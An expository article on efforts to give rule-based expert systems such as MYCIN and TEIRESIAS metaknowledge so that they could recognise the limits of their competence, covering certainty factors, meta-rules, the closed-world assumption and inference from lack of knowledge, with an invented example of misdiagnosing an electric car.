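# Metaknowledge in expert systems: attempts to make rule-based programs recognise the limits of their competence

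## What would it mean for an expert system to know its limits?

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge taken from human specialists, usually written as if-then rules. The approach grew out of work at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s. By 1987, when Lenat and Feigenbaum reviewed it in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, there were thousands of such programs in fields including engineering, geology, finance and machine repair. A good one could match the specialists within its field but could give a confident wrong answer outside it, with nothing in the output to mark the difference. From the mid-1970s, researchers tried to fix this with metaknowledge (knowledge about knowledge, such as what a rule is for or when it applies), so that a program could detect when a case was beyond its competence and pass it to a person.

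### Rules, backward chaining and certainty factors

The usual model of an expert system is MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's 1984 book, divides the program into a store of knowledge and an inference engine, which applies that knowledge to the case. Most of the store is the rule base, a collection of if-then rules. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a typical rule: if the organism is gram-positive (it holds a laboratory dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, .7, that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975, and Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, put the number at 450.

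MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for rules that could establish it, rather than running rules forwards from known facts. Its first goal was to find out whether the patient had an organism that needed treatment. Under one rule, organisms associated with significant disease need treatment, so the program next had to find out whether the organism was significant. Under one of the five rules for deciding this, an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant, so MYCIN needed the site of the culture. It asked the doctor only at this point, because no rule could establish the site. This approach conveniently limited MYCIN's questions to facts that some rule needed, but it also meant that a fact that appeared in no rule never came up.

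The .7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain) that the specialist supplies with the rule. Heckerman (1992), in *The Certainty Factor Model*, describes it as the standard way of managing uncertainty in rule-based systems. The user's answers count as 1 unless the user gives a lower figure. A premise is as certain as its least certain condition, and the program multiplies that certainty by the rule's own factor to get the certainty of the conclusion. In one of Shortliffe's examples, MYCIN has recorded an organism as gram-negative (1.0), rod-shaped (.8) and aerobic (.6). The premise therefore gets .6, and with a rule factor of .8 the conclusion gets .48. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, the program combines them as X + Y(1 − X), so further support always moves the total towards 1. If the best-supported value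 has a certainty of .2 or less, MYCIN treats the matter as not known.

### A car that will not start

The following example is invented. Suppose a mechanic and a programmer write a small rule base, in MYCIN's style, to find out why a car will not start. Four of the rules matter here:

1. If the engine does not crank when the driver tries to start the car, and the gear selector is in park or neutral, then the fault is in the starting circuit (.95).
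2. If the fault is in the starting circuit, and the car has stood unused for more than two weeks, then the starter battery is flat (.9).
3. If the fault is in the starting circuit, and there was frost overnight, then the starter battery is flat (.6).
4. If the engine cranks but does not fire, and there is no smell of petrol, then no fuel is reaching the engine (.7).

The owner of an electric car consults the program and truthfully answers that the engine does not crank, the selector is in park or neutral, the car has stood for more than two weeks, and there was frost overnight. Rule 1 gives a certainty of .95 for a fault in the starting circuit. Rule 2 then gives .95 × .9 = .855 for a flat starter battery, and rule 3 gives .95 × .6 = .57. The program combines the two and reports a flat starter battery with a certainty of .855 + .57 × .145, or about .94.

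The car is electric, so it has no engine and no starter battery, and the small battery for its lights and electronics is fine. It won't move because the charging cable is still plugged in, and the manufacturer designed the car not to move until someone unplugs it. The rule base has no term for the type of drive, so the program could not ask about it and the owner had no way to enter it. A question about the smell of petrol might have hinted to the owner that the program assumed a petrol car, but the program never asked it, because Rule 4 failed on its first condition and a program of this kind drops a rule as soon as one condition fails.

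### Missing facts, missing rules and misapplied rules

Small changes to the example distinguish three kinds of ignorance. The first is a missing fact about the case. Suppose the car is an ordinary petrol car and the driver, who borrowed it yesterday, doesn't know how long it stood. MYCIN let the doctor type UNKNOWN, and it then ignored any rule that depended on the answer. Doing the same here removes rule 2 and lowers the certainty from .94 to .57. A program can report this kind of ignorance fairly easily, because its records identify the missing fact. According to Buchanan, MYCIN made a best guess from the facts it had, and if too many were missing it told the user that it could reach no reliable conclusion.

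Now suppose the petrol car cranks without firing and smells strongly of petrol. The driver can answer every question, but no rule reaches a conclusion, because the mechanic forgot about flooded engines. The session ends with an empty list of possible causes, which a program can detect.

It is not always that clean. A certainty factor of 0 can mean that there is no evidence at all or that the evidence for and against cancels out. A missing rule can also do its damage further along the chain. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, deleted one rule from MYCIN to show off a debugging tool. Without it the program could not establish the category of an organism. Another rule had "the category is not known" among its conditions, so that rule fired, and MYCIN listed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* among the probable causes, which the expert at the keyboard rejected. A hole in the rule base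 had turned into evidence about the patient. (The closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever a program cannot derive is false, makes a general policy of a similar step.)

With the electric car, the rules do reach a conclusion, but it does not hold for this case. The program has an answer to every question it asked and a well-supported value for its goal, so its records indicate a successful session.

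MYCIN could also fail this way. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that if a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. McCarthy also reports that when a doctor entered a bacterium that was new since the program's completion, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", which was a nuisance but hard to mistake for advice.

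MYCIN described each case through a fixed set of clinical parameters, 65 of them in 1975. Values for all the parameters would specify the patient's condition completely only if the set included everything clinically relevant. Shortliffe called the idea that it did "a dubious assumption at present".

The harm a misapplied rule does depends partly on who reads the answer. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment as well, and thought MYCIN did reasonably well for users who had common sense and understood its limitations. Some of the specialists he consulted thought it usable only for experiments, because the program itself had no knowledge of those limitations. The owner of the electric car will probably see that the diagnosis is wrong. But people consult an expert system because they lack the specialist's knowledge, and many of its mistakes will be ones that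 only a specialist would spot. An empty list or a low number at least gives these users a reason to look elsewhere, whereas a diagnosis of a flat battery at .94 encourages them to stop looking.

### Why the certainty factor does not reveal the error

The owner of a petrol car whose battery really is flat could give the same four answers. The program would then get identical input for the two cars and have to return .94 for both, so no cut-off on that number could separate them. A program that computed proper probabilities from the same four questions would also have to treat the cars alike. If electric cars are rare, .94 may even be a fair figure when averaged over everyone who uses the program, but that does not help the owner of the electric car.

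Shortliffe writes CF[h,E] for the certainty of a hypothesis h on evidence E. The mechanic who put .95 on rule 1 had in mind cars with combustion engines, and so was estimating

CF[starting-circuit fault, no cranking & selector in park & combustion engine].

The rule base stores the number as

CF[starting-circuit fault, no cranking & selector in park].

The missing condition was too obvious to write down. For the electric car, the correct certainty value is −1, but doubt can enter the calculation only through a weak condition in the premise or through the rule's own factor. Neither reflects the missing condition here, because the owner answered truthfully, which gives every condition the owner supplied a value of 1, and the mechanic set the factors before this case arose.

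More rules can make matters worse. Buchanan describes redundancy as expert systems' basic way of coping with uncertainty, because an error in one line of reasoning does little harm if many others support the same conclusion. This works when the errors are independent. Rules 2 and 3 both build on rule 1 and inherit its unstated condition, so the frost rule raised the total from .855 to .94 without providing the independent check it should have.

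A program with a causal model of the car might have caught the mistake, but only if its builders had allowed for cars without starter motors. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, call MYCIN shallow because most of its chains of reasoning are short, and they add that it has no model of how diseases cause symptoms. The car program is similar. It gets from silence to a flat battery in two steps and contains no description of a starter motor, so it cannot discover that this car lacks one.

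### Competence boundary, coverage, scope check and referral

A system's competence boundary separates the cases it handles acceptably from those it does not. Its coverage is the set of cases for which the rule base contains relevant rules. The edge of coverage roughly matches the competence boundary when the problem is missing rules, as with the flooded engine, which lies outside both. But a program cannot locate its boundary just by checking whether its rules apply, because three rules apply to the electric car and agree with one another, yet the case is outside the competence boundary.

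A scope check tests whether a case is of the kind the designers built the system for. The car program would need only one question before the diagnosis, which is whether the car has a petrol or diesel engine. If it has neither, the program can make a referral, which means passing the case to a person instead of answering it. The check works because it uses a fact that none of the diagnostic rules uses, and it takes almost no time to run.

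The difficulty is that a mechanic who forgot electric cars when writing the rules may well forget them again when writing the check. Bobrow and colleagues say that the knowledge engineer, who turns the specialist's knowledge into rules, should work out with the specialist the limits of that knowledge and the conditions under which it stops applying. They add that in systems of MYCIN's type the stored knowledge often does not include its own limitations. MYCIN's scope also changed during the project. At first the program did not cover infections by viruses or fungi, and the team added them when it took up meningitis, where they are important causes.

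Researchers used the term "brittleness" for a sharp loss of performance on cases the designers did not anticipate. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe programs that work on a high plateau of competence and "fall off precipitously" at its edge. For example, a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They add that people fall off too, but from a broader plateau and more gently, because they have layers of general knowledge underneath. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed giving programs those layers as a very large store of everyday facts. This would widen the range of cases a program could handle, whereas a scope check tries to detect cases outside the existing range.

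Buchanan's 1981 survey raised the prospect of programs that would be useful, perform at a high level, explain their reasoning, and assist "in a broad range of unanticipated situations". It cited evidence of high performance within MYCIN's field. Eight outside experts, who did not know which recommendations came from a computer, gave MYCIN 52 points out of 80 on ten meningitis cases, against 50 for the best of the Stanford faculty. But the survey's table of the state of the art lists "little knowledge of own scope and limitations", and Buchanan acknowledged that the programs offered little guidance on whether a new problem was suitable for them or where their expertise ended.

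## What did the first programs with metaknowledge know about their own rules?

Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, at Stanford in the mid-1970s to let medical specialists correct and extend MYCIN's rules without a programmer's help. TEIRESIAS therefore needed information about what those rules contained and how MYCIN used them. In *Meta-Level Knowledge*, Davis and Buchanan (1977) treated this information as a kind of knowledge in its own right, and they later expanded the paper for the 1984 book on MYCIN.

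They wanted metaknowledge mainly to let a program "know what it knows", meaning that it could examine its rules, generalise about them, reason about them and direct their use, as well as apply them. They call knowledge about the field itself, such as diseases or machine faults, object-level knowledge. Among the things worth recording about a piece of object-level knowledge, they list its likely utility, its speed, its side effects and its "range of applicability". The car program did not record the last of these, since nothing in it stated that the rules about starting apply only to cars with engines. TEIRESIAS's metaknowledge mostly concerned things other than range of applicability.

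### Four forms of metaknowledge

Davis and Buchanan classify metaknowledge along two dimensions. One is its subject: representation-specific metaknowledge describes how the program stores its knowledge, such as the parts that make up a rule, while domain-specific metaknowledge describes the content, however the program encodes it. The other is its source, because people supply some metaknowledge and the program derives the rest from information it already holds. TEIRESIAS had four forms:

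| Form | What it describes | Subject | Source | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model | What a typical rule on a topic contains | Domain-specific | Derived from the rules | Interpreting and checking new rules |
| Schema | The structure of a type of data | Representation-specific | The system's designers | Adding new terms |
| Function template | The parts of a condition in a rule | Representation-specific | The system's designers | Writing and reading the code of rules |
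| Meta-rule | Which rules to try, and in what order | Domain-specific | The people who write the rules | Guiding a consultation |

Only meta-rules directly changed how MYCIN worked through a patient's case. The other forms mainly helped the people who were building the rule base.

A schema records the parts of a type of data, its links to other data, its current members, its place in a hierarchy of types, and bookkeeping information such as its author. Davis and Buchanan's example replaces the medical terms with investment ones. An expert enters a rule that recommends shares in Georgia-Pacific, a name new to the program. TEIRESIAS prints that it cannot interpret the words, confirms with the expert that they name a stock, and retrieves the schema for stock names. The schema has one slot for the markets where a stock trades and another for its risk class, so the program prompts the expert for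 each. When the expert enters AMEX as the risk class, the program rejects it as unrecognised and prompts again. This process handles the same sort of gap as when MYCIN answered the name of a new bacterium with "unrecognized response", but an expert must be at the keyboard to fill the slots.

Each condition in a MYCIN rule is a call to a small function, and a function template lists the arguments that function takes. The template for the function SAME has places for an object, an attribute and a value. The condition "the patient's infection is primary bacteremia" fills them with the patient, the infection and primary bacteremia. TEIRESIAS used templates to write the code for new rules, and to take existing rules apart and find which attributes they mention. The rule models and meta-rules both depend on that second use.

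### Rule models

TEIRESIAS computed its rule models from whatever rules MYCIN had. It first grouped the rules by their conclusions. For example, it put every rule that concluded anything about an organism's category in one group, divided that group into rules that affirmed a category and rules that denied one, and then subdivided those by particular category. For each group of at least two rules, the program used the templates to take the rules apart, found the attributes that appeared often enough to pass a threshold, and looked for attributes that tended to appear together. It recomputed the relevant models whenever someone changed a rule.

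Davis prints the program's model of rules that affirm a category, which it had built from six rules. According to this model, such rules typically mention the organism's gram stain and its shape, each with a strength of 3.83. Those that mention the site of the culture and the type of infection also typically mention the organism's portal of entry (the route by which it got into the body), with a strength of 1.23. Davis leaves the exact definition of these strengths to his thesis, but they look like sums of certainty factors. In Davis and Buchanan's version, the six rules carry the numbers .33, .70, .80, .90, 1.0 and 1.0, which add up to 4.73. The model gives this same strength to the one thing all six rules do, which is to conclude about category. Only .33 and .90 add up to 1.23, so the pattern about the portal of entry probably came from two rules.

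TEIRESIAS used this pattern later in the debugging session for which Davis had deleted a rule. The expert typed a replacement, that if the infection is primary bacteremia and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS had no model specific to rules that conclude Enterobacteriaceae, so it used the more general model for affirming any category. The new rule mentioned the site and the infection but not the portal of entry, so the program printed "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis, but did you know", followed by the pattern, and offered to write the missing clause.

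When the expert accepted, TEIRESIAS took the function SAME from the model and the value from the patient's record, which gave "the portal of entry of the organism is GI" (the gastrointestinal tract). The value had to match this patient, or the new rule would not have fired and the error would have remained. Davis points out that the clause was therefore only a plausible guess, because the right condition might be more general. TEIRESIAS also suggested that the rule draw a conclusion about the organism's identity, as similar rules did, but the expert refused.

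A check of this kind can catch a missing clause only if neighbouring rules have it. None of the car rules mentions the type of drive, so a model computed from them would not include it, and another rule that omitted it would look typical. Davis acknowledges that the method assumes the existing rules are correct and are a good guide to future ones. When they are not, he writes, the system may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". He also suggests letting the expert review each pattern as the program finds it, to separate accidental correlations from real ones. This review seems especially necessary for patterns based on two rules.

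### Ranking topics by the number of rules

Davis used the rule models for two further abilities, which he labelled "knowing what you know" and "knowing what you don't know". The first was the ability to answer questions about the rule base. If a user asked how MYCIN decides that an organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the program could use the model to answer that such rules generally use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape of the organism, and that the last two tend to appear together. It then listed the five rules and offered to print them.

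For the second ability, Davis measured a model's overall strength by the number of rules behind it, which ranged from 2 to 35, and the strength of their inferences. TEIRESIAS kept the models in order from weakest to strongest, and an expert could type "WHAT WOULD YOU LIKE TO KNOW?" to have it go through the topics in that order. In the printed session, it reports that it has only two rules for concluding that an organism is enterococcus and prompts the expert for another. When the expert declines, it moves on to infective endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining), for which it also has two.

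This is the closest TEIRESIAS came to representing its own ignorance, and Davis called it primitive. The measure reflects how much the program has on a subject, but not how much there is to know. Three or four rules may cover everything known about one subject, while a hundred may be too few for another. Topics with fewer than two rules had no model, so they could not appear in the ranking. The flooded engine, for which the mechanic wrote no rule, would be missing from both the list of weak topics and the diagnosis.

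Davis saw no easy way to tell from a rule base alone that it was incomplete. A check could not require a rule for every attribute, for example, because no rule could deduce a patient's name, and there is no well-defined list of attributes to exempt. He thought the problem mattered partly because solving it would also help the program that gives the advice. The ranking was only for the expert who maintained the rules, so it did not warn a doctor who consulted MYCIN about a patient with endocarditis.

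### Meta-rules and the list of rules to try

Meta-rules, which are rules whose conclusions are about other rules, were the part of the system that operated during a consultation. MYCIN normally tried every rule that could bear on its current goal. *Strategies* (1980), a draft chapter of Davis's book on TEIRESIAS, reports that no goal had more than about 50 such rules in June 1978, so trying them all was still practical. Davis expected rule bases to grow until this was no longer practical, a condition he called saturation, and he introduced meta-rules as a way to shorten or reorder the list of rules to try.

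With one level of meta-rules, the program finds the value of an attribute as follows:

1. It collects the list L of rules that conclude about the attribute.
2. It collects the meta-rules that go with the same attribute.
3. It evaluates the meta-rules, which may produce conclusions about the utility and order of the rules in L.
4. It deletes from L every rule with a utility of −1 and sorts the rest, applying any required order first and then putting the more useful rules ahead.
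5. It evaluates the rules that remain in L, which may produce conclusions about the attribute.

METARULE001 has two conditions. The culture did not come from a sterile source, and there are rules that mention in their premise a previous organism that may be the same as the current one. The conclusion is that it is "definite (1.0)" that none of those rules is going to be useful. Suppose MYCIN wants the identity of an organism from a non-sterile site. The program collects all the rules about identity, and the meta-rule's second condition searches their code for the attribute SAMEBUG, which stands for a possible match with an earlier organism. Each rule that contains it gets a utility of −1, and the program deletes it before any rule about identity has fired. (The prose of the 1984 chapter applies this meta-rule to sterile sites, but the printed rule, its code and the explanation in *Strategies*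 all make it non-sterile.)

METARULE002 changes the order in which the program tries its rules. It applies when the infection is a pelvic abscess and some rules mention Enterobacteriaceae in their premise while others mention gram-positive rods. There is then suggestive evidence (.4) that the program should try the Enterobacteriaceae rules first. *Strategies* prints "conclusion" where the 1984 version has "premise". "Conclusion" fits the medical reason better, because Enterobacteriaceae are common in pelvic abscesses and the program should therefore start with the rules that could identify them.

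The .4 is an ordinary certainty factor. If one meta-rule gives .6 for trying group X before group Y and another gives .4 for the reverse, MYCIN's usual arithmetic determines the order. Davis also allowed for meta-rules about meta-rules, with no limit on the number of levels. By 1980 he had found no example of a second-level rule, though he had not actively looked for one.

A meta-rule picks out rules by describing their content, so nobody has to list them by name. Davis called this content-directed invocation. METARULE001 stops applying to a rule if someone removes its mention of a previous organism, and automatically applies to any new rule that mentions one.

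### Utility and validity

Davis and Buchanan state that meta-rules draw conclusions about the utility of rules, not their validity. METARULE001 marks the rules it deletes as likely to fail rather than as wrong for the case. Trying them would waste time, since they might fail only after a lot of computation on their premises. Davis and Buchanan argue that if meta-rules did draw conclusions about validity, it might make more sense to remove the meta-rule and add its condition to the premise of each rule concerned.

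So although their definition of metaknowledge includes a rule's range of applicability, the meta-rules they built were not meant to record it. By their standard, rule 1 in the car example is very useful for the electric car, because its premise succeeds immediately and supports a strong conclusion. Ranking the rules by utility might well have moved rule 1 to the front of the list, even though its conclusion is false for a car without a starter motor.

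METARULE001 is a less clear case than their account suggests. *Strategies* explains that an infection can return after a temporary cure, perhaps up to a month later, so the identity of an earlier organism is evidence about the current one. It then calls this reasoning "not valid" when the sample is not sterile. If the deleted rules' own conditions would have failed anyway, deleting them only saves time. But if the rules would have fired, the meta-rule has blocked a bad inference and is in effect a check on validity.

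The general evidence favours the time-saving interpretation. *Strategies* reports that meta-rules usually did not change MYCIN's final result, because the program still tried every rule left on the list. Reordering could change the answer only if a rule with a certainty of 1.0 succeeded and ended the search early. Davis's main argument for reordering was that the program might "appear more rational", since it would try the more appropriate lines of reasoning first.

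The same mechanism could have handled a limit on validity. Suppose the mechanic later remembers that some cars are electric. One repair, in line with Davis and Buchanan's argument, is to add "the car has a combustion engine" to the premise of rule 1. Rules 2 and 3 would then fail too, because they depend on rule 1. The alternative is a meta-rule: if the car has no combustion engine, every rule that mentions the starting circuit is useless. In Davis's system a meta-rule could apply to every attribute of an object, here the car, and its conditions could prompt questions to the user, so the program could ask about the type of drive. For an electric car, it would then delete rules 1, 2 and 3 and report no likely cause.

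Both repairs depend on someone thinking of electric cars, and they give the same result for this one car. They differ when the mechanic later adds another rule about the starting circuit. With the first repair, the mechanic may have to remember to add the extra condition to the new rule, while the meta-rule would cover it automatically. Davis's own case for content-directed invocation therefore counts against moving every limit on validity back into the individual rules.

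Davis's meta-rules also gave the program few ways to act on a doubt. They could prune or reorder a list, but they could not switch the program to a different method or pass the case to a person. They ran before the object-level rules, so they could not react when one of those rules failed, although Davis thought such a failure might be very informative. He proposed "after-the-fact" meta-rules that would test the strength of the conclusions so far and perhaps send the program back to explore more paths. These would have brought TEIRESIAS closer to the separate competence modules of later projects. They would not have helped with the electric car, because its diagnosis had a certainty of .94 and would presumably have passed any test of strength.

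The program also could not check whether an object-level rule was medically sound. It could search a rule's code to establish that the rule drew a conclusion about Enterobacteriaceae, but according to *Strategies*, determining whether that conclusion was medically justified would take much more inference. Even this search worked only because MYCIN's rules were short, used medical terms and followed a fixed format.

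### What "know what it knows" amounted to

In *Conclusions* (1980), the last chapter of the draft, Davis repeats the claim that the program is aware of its areas of ignorance as well as its knowledge, but adds that this is true only in a rudimentary sense. The evidence is that the rule models let the program summarise its rules on a topic and rank its topics by strength. Both abilities provide information about the rule base as a whole, not a judgement about a particular patient.

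*Conclusions* also proposes four tests of whether a program understands itself: whether it can explain its behaviour, explain what it knows, change its behaviour, and change the content of its knowledge. TEIRESIAS and MYCIN together could do some of each, mainly where the behaviour or knowledge was in rules. A program could pass all four and still misdiagnose the electric car, because passing does not require it to recognise a case it should not attempt.

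Davis called the program "still quite rough" and had not yet given it to users for rigorous testing. He did not know whether its comments on new rules would help an expert or get in the way, and he compared it to an overeager student who keeps trying to guess what the instructor will say next. It handled one rule at a time, but he thought it should work on the scale of a whole day's teaching. It could explain a decision that came from a rule, but it had no access to most of the ordinary code that ran the rules.

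One of Davis's doubts bears directly on unstated conditions. The programmer whom TEIRESIAS was meant to replace translated a doctor's statements into LISP, the language of MYCIN's rules, and also reinterpreted what new experts said until they learned to see their field in the program's terms. Davis asked what might go wrong if the expert and the program had different models of the world and nobody recognised it. A human assistant might at least ask a mechanic whether "car" includes electric ones. Davis thought it would be difficult to build this ability into the system.

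### The 1981 programme

The idea soon spread beyond MYCIN. In *Overview of Meta-Cognition*, Davis (1981) drafted notes for a chapter by Lenat, Davis, Doyle, Genesereth, Goldstein and Schrobe that would treat metaknowledge as a general part of expertise. Davis argues that besides solving problems, experts can explain their solutions, learn more about their field, and reorganise how they work in response to experience. The group wanted programs to acquire each of these abilities.

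Davis used the example of a chemical or oil spill in a stream at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. From a description of the problem, he picked out the statements that were about knowledge. One was that chemical analysis takes from one to several days, and another was that a sample may have weathered too much for comparison with standard oils to be completely reliable. He noted that people describe their fields this way all the time, with remarks such as "this rule is mostly right, except under the following conditions". The notes propose that programs represent such information explicitly. This would require more than the meta-rules provided, because an exception of this kind limits where a rule is valid.

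The notes divide metaknowledge into three kinds. Meta-rules contain strategic metaknowledge, such as advice to try cheap clean-up materials before expensive ones. Descriptive metaknowledge covers the justification, certainty, reliability, cost and accuracy of a piece of knowledge. A good system designer uses systemic metaknowledge, including how complete and consistent the available knowledge is, to choose a program's overall structure.

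Justifications were the most promising of these for finding the limits of a rule. Davis imagines three rules that recommend lime for spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. Lime neutralises all three acids, and with sulphuric acid it also forms an insoluble compound that settles out of the water. If the lime runs out, someone might suggest lye, which also neutralises acid but forms a soluble compound with sulphuric acid. The program should make the substitution only in rules that use lime solely to neutralise the acid. It could identify those rules if it had a record of why each one works, since "if the spill is sulphuric acid, use lime" doesn't give the reason. Similarly, if a note recorded that rule 1 assumes a starter motor, the car program could check for one, provided it also had a description of the car's parts.

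Existing systems had little of this knowledge about their rules. MYCIN stored its justifications as plain text and journal references, which a doctor could read but the program could not reason with. For certainty, Davis could cite MYCIN's certainty factors and the likelihood ratios of Prospector, another expert system. He had no system to cite for accuracy or for reliability, meaning how good a method is in general, and wrote "Any examples?" under both.

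## How can a program tell that it has no answer?

During a consultation, the doctor did not have TEIRESIAS's ranking of weak topics, and MYCIN had only simple ways of detecting that it had no answer. These methods depended on distinguishing "unknown" from "false".

### Unknown and false in MYCIN

When MYCIN needed a fact, it could ask the doctor or apply its rules. For laboratory results and similar data, it asked first and tried its rules only if the doctor did not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first and asked only if they failed. It searched for each fact at most once, so a value still missing after the search normally stayed missing for the rest of the session.

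Shortliffe reports that the team chose MYCIN's threshold of .2 for treating a value as known empirically, reasoning that a lower figure means there is virtually no reasonable hypothesis. *EMYCIN CF vs. Probability Theory*, a page of course notes on EMYCIN, which is MYCIN without its medical knowledge, gives a more practical reason. If a program has already found certainty factors of .01, .02 and .001 for the first three conditions of a rule, asking the user about the fourth would be pointless. The notes acknowledge that the cut-off can stop several weak pieces of evidence from adding up, but report that this does not seem to matter in practice. Neither explanation relates the .2 threshold to how often MYCIN's conclusions were wrong.

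The people who wrote MYCIN's rules could test for a value in several ways, which treated missing evidence differently. Suppose a rule has a condition about whether an organism is a streptococcus:

| Function in the condition | Evidence for (.6) | No evidence (0) | Evidence against (−.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAME | holds | fails | fails |
| MIGHTBE | holds | holds | fails |
| VNOTKNOWN | fails | holds | fails |
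| NOTSAME | fails | holds | holds |
| THOUGHTNOT | fails | fails | holds |

A rule that uses the function NOTSAME treats an untested organism the same way as one that tests have ruled out, whereas a rule that uses the function THOUGHTNOT requires evidence against the organism.

MYCIN's top-level rule recommended drugs if some organism required treatment, and otherwise told the doctor that the patient needed none. According to Shortliffe, an "otherwise" clause took effect only if the program knew the premise to be false. If the program could not tell whether the premise was true or false, it ignored the rule. Without this distinction, it could have told a doctor that no treatment was needed when it had merely failed to find out.

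### The closed-world assumption

Many programs that answered questions from stored facts did not distinguish between what was false and what they could not prove. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gave a formal account of this convention, called the closed-world assumption. Under it, if a program cannot prove a basic fact from what it has stored, it takes the fact to be false. Under the open-world assumption, the fact remains unknown until the program proves or disproves it.

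Reiter's example is a school with four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The data base records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, an open-world program finds nobody, because the data base contains no negative facts. A closed-world program answers c and d. Without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to enter the eight facts about who does not teach whom, and in most fields negative facts far outnumber positive ones.

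Now suppose that d does teach B, but nobody has entered that fact yet. The open-world program still draws no conclusion about d. The closed-world program wrongly asserts that d does not teach B, and it states this as definitely as its correct answer about c.

Reiter stated that the convention assumes complete knowledge of the field, and thought that most applications justified this. An airline's timetable probably does, since the airline decides which flights exist. But under the convention, the program can infer either the truth or the negation of every basic fact, so it can never report that it lacks an answer.

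The same applies to rules. A textbook section, *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, explains that under this assumption, the rules for a fact cover every case in which the fact is true, so a fact without rules is false. The mechanic in the car example wrote no rule for flooded engines, so under the closed-world assumption the program would answer "no" if the owner asked whether the engine was flooded.

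Sometimes the assumption leads to a contradiction. Suppose the mechanic records that either the fuse or the relay has failed. The program cannot prove that the fuse has failed, so it assumes that the fuse has not failed, and it does the same for the relay. Together, these assumptions contradict the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent data base of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one unnegated part. An ordinary if-then rule with a single positive conclusion has this form, so a rule base made only of such rules avoids the contradiction. It can still make the error about d, which produces no contradiction.

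Reiter also proved that purely negative statements have no influence on the answers from such a data base. If a mechanic tests the relay and records that it works, the program gives the same answers as if nobody had tested it. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* treats the closed-world assumption as one of several kinds of default reasoning. Its epigraph, "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know", describes the danger well.

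### "If it were true, I would have heard of it"

People also conclude that something is false because they have no record of it, but they do so selectively. Allan Collins and his colleagues at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman studied how people do this, and built some of the results into SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through dialogue. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (1975), Collins, Warnock and colleagues point out that a program with no volcanoes stored for the United States should perhaps answer "I don't know" when asked whether the country has any.

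SCHOLAR could answer "no" if an item was missing from a list marked as complete, or if it found a contradiction. Its list of Argentina's northern neighbours was marked as complete, so it could deny that Uruguay was one of them. It could deny that São Paulo is in Chile because São Paulo is in Brazil. When it found neither basis for a "no", as with the question of whether São Paulo is a port, it could reply that it did not know, or try what Collins and colleagues call a lack-of-knowledge inference.

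One example is whether Guyana produces rubber. SCHOLAR had rubber stored for Peru and Colombia, but not for Guyana. The more it had stored about Guyana's agriculture, and the more important rubber was in the entries for the other two countries, the more confidently it could conclude that an entry would exist if Guyana produced rubber. This is roughly the reverse of induction, which would extend a property of several countries to another that the reasoner knows less about.

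In *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning*, Collins gives the general form of this inference. People assume that they would know of something if it were true, so they take not knowing of it as a sign that it is false. If Henry Kissinger were 6 feet 6 inches tall, for example, most people who follow politics would have heard that he was very tall. Collins lists seven conditions that make the conclusion more certain. The person and the property should be important, and the reasoner should know a lot about both. The reasoner should also know similar properties of the same person and similar people with the same property. Finally, the property should be unlikely, because it is then more likely to be false to begin with and would be more noticeable if true.

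A little probability theory shows what these conditions do. Let p be the probability that a statement is true before anyone checks the store, and d the probability that the store would contain it if it were true. If the store contains no false statements, the probability that a missing statement is nevertheless true is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Let d be the probability that the program would have a statement if it were true. If a statement starts with a probability of .5, failing to find it lowers that to about .09 when d is .9, but only to about .47 when d is .1. The closed-world assumption sets d at 1 for every statement. Most of Collins's conditions are signs that d is high, so inferring that a missing statement is false is only as reliable as those signs.

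Inferences from missing information can be wrong. When an interviewer asked one man whether the Nile was longer than the Mekong, he said he thought so, because a book on rivers that he had read at school included the Nile and the Amazon but not the Mekong. He then realised that the book might have selected rivers for reasons other than length, since the omission might reflect "an American view" at a time when the Mekong seemed unimportant to Americans. Another man wrongly concluded that Venezuela was the only South American country making money from oil, presumably because he had never heard about the smaller amounts that other countries made.

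Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested how people weigh such evidence. Fourteen students rated the likelihood of events in short stories on a scale from −5 to +5. In one story, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students judged whether she had seen a robin and forgotten it. Across the stories, the average rating was 1.26 when the students knew nothing about the person's memory and −0.78 when they knew the person did not remember the event. It fell to −1.46 if the person was an expert on the subject, but only to −0.10 for a novice. The drop was larger for memorable things, such as robins, than for less memorable ones, such as wrens.

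Gentner and Collins also tested whether people judge their own expertise by how many similar facts come to mind. With another fourteen students, they varied whether the person in the story remembered two similar items or five. If people judged their expertise this way, a failure to remember the target should have counted for more with five items. It counted for less, lowering the average rating by .63 points with five items and by 1.32 with two.

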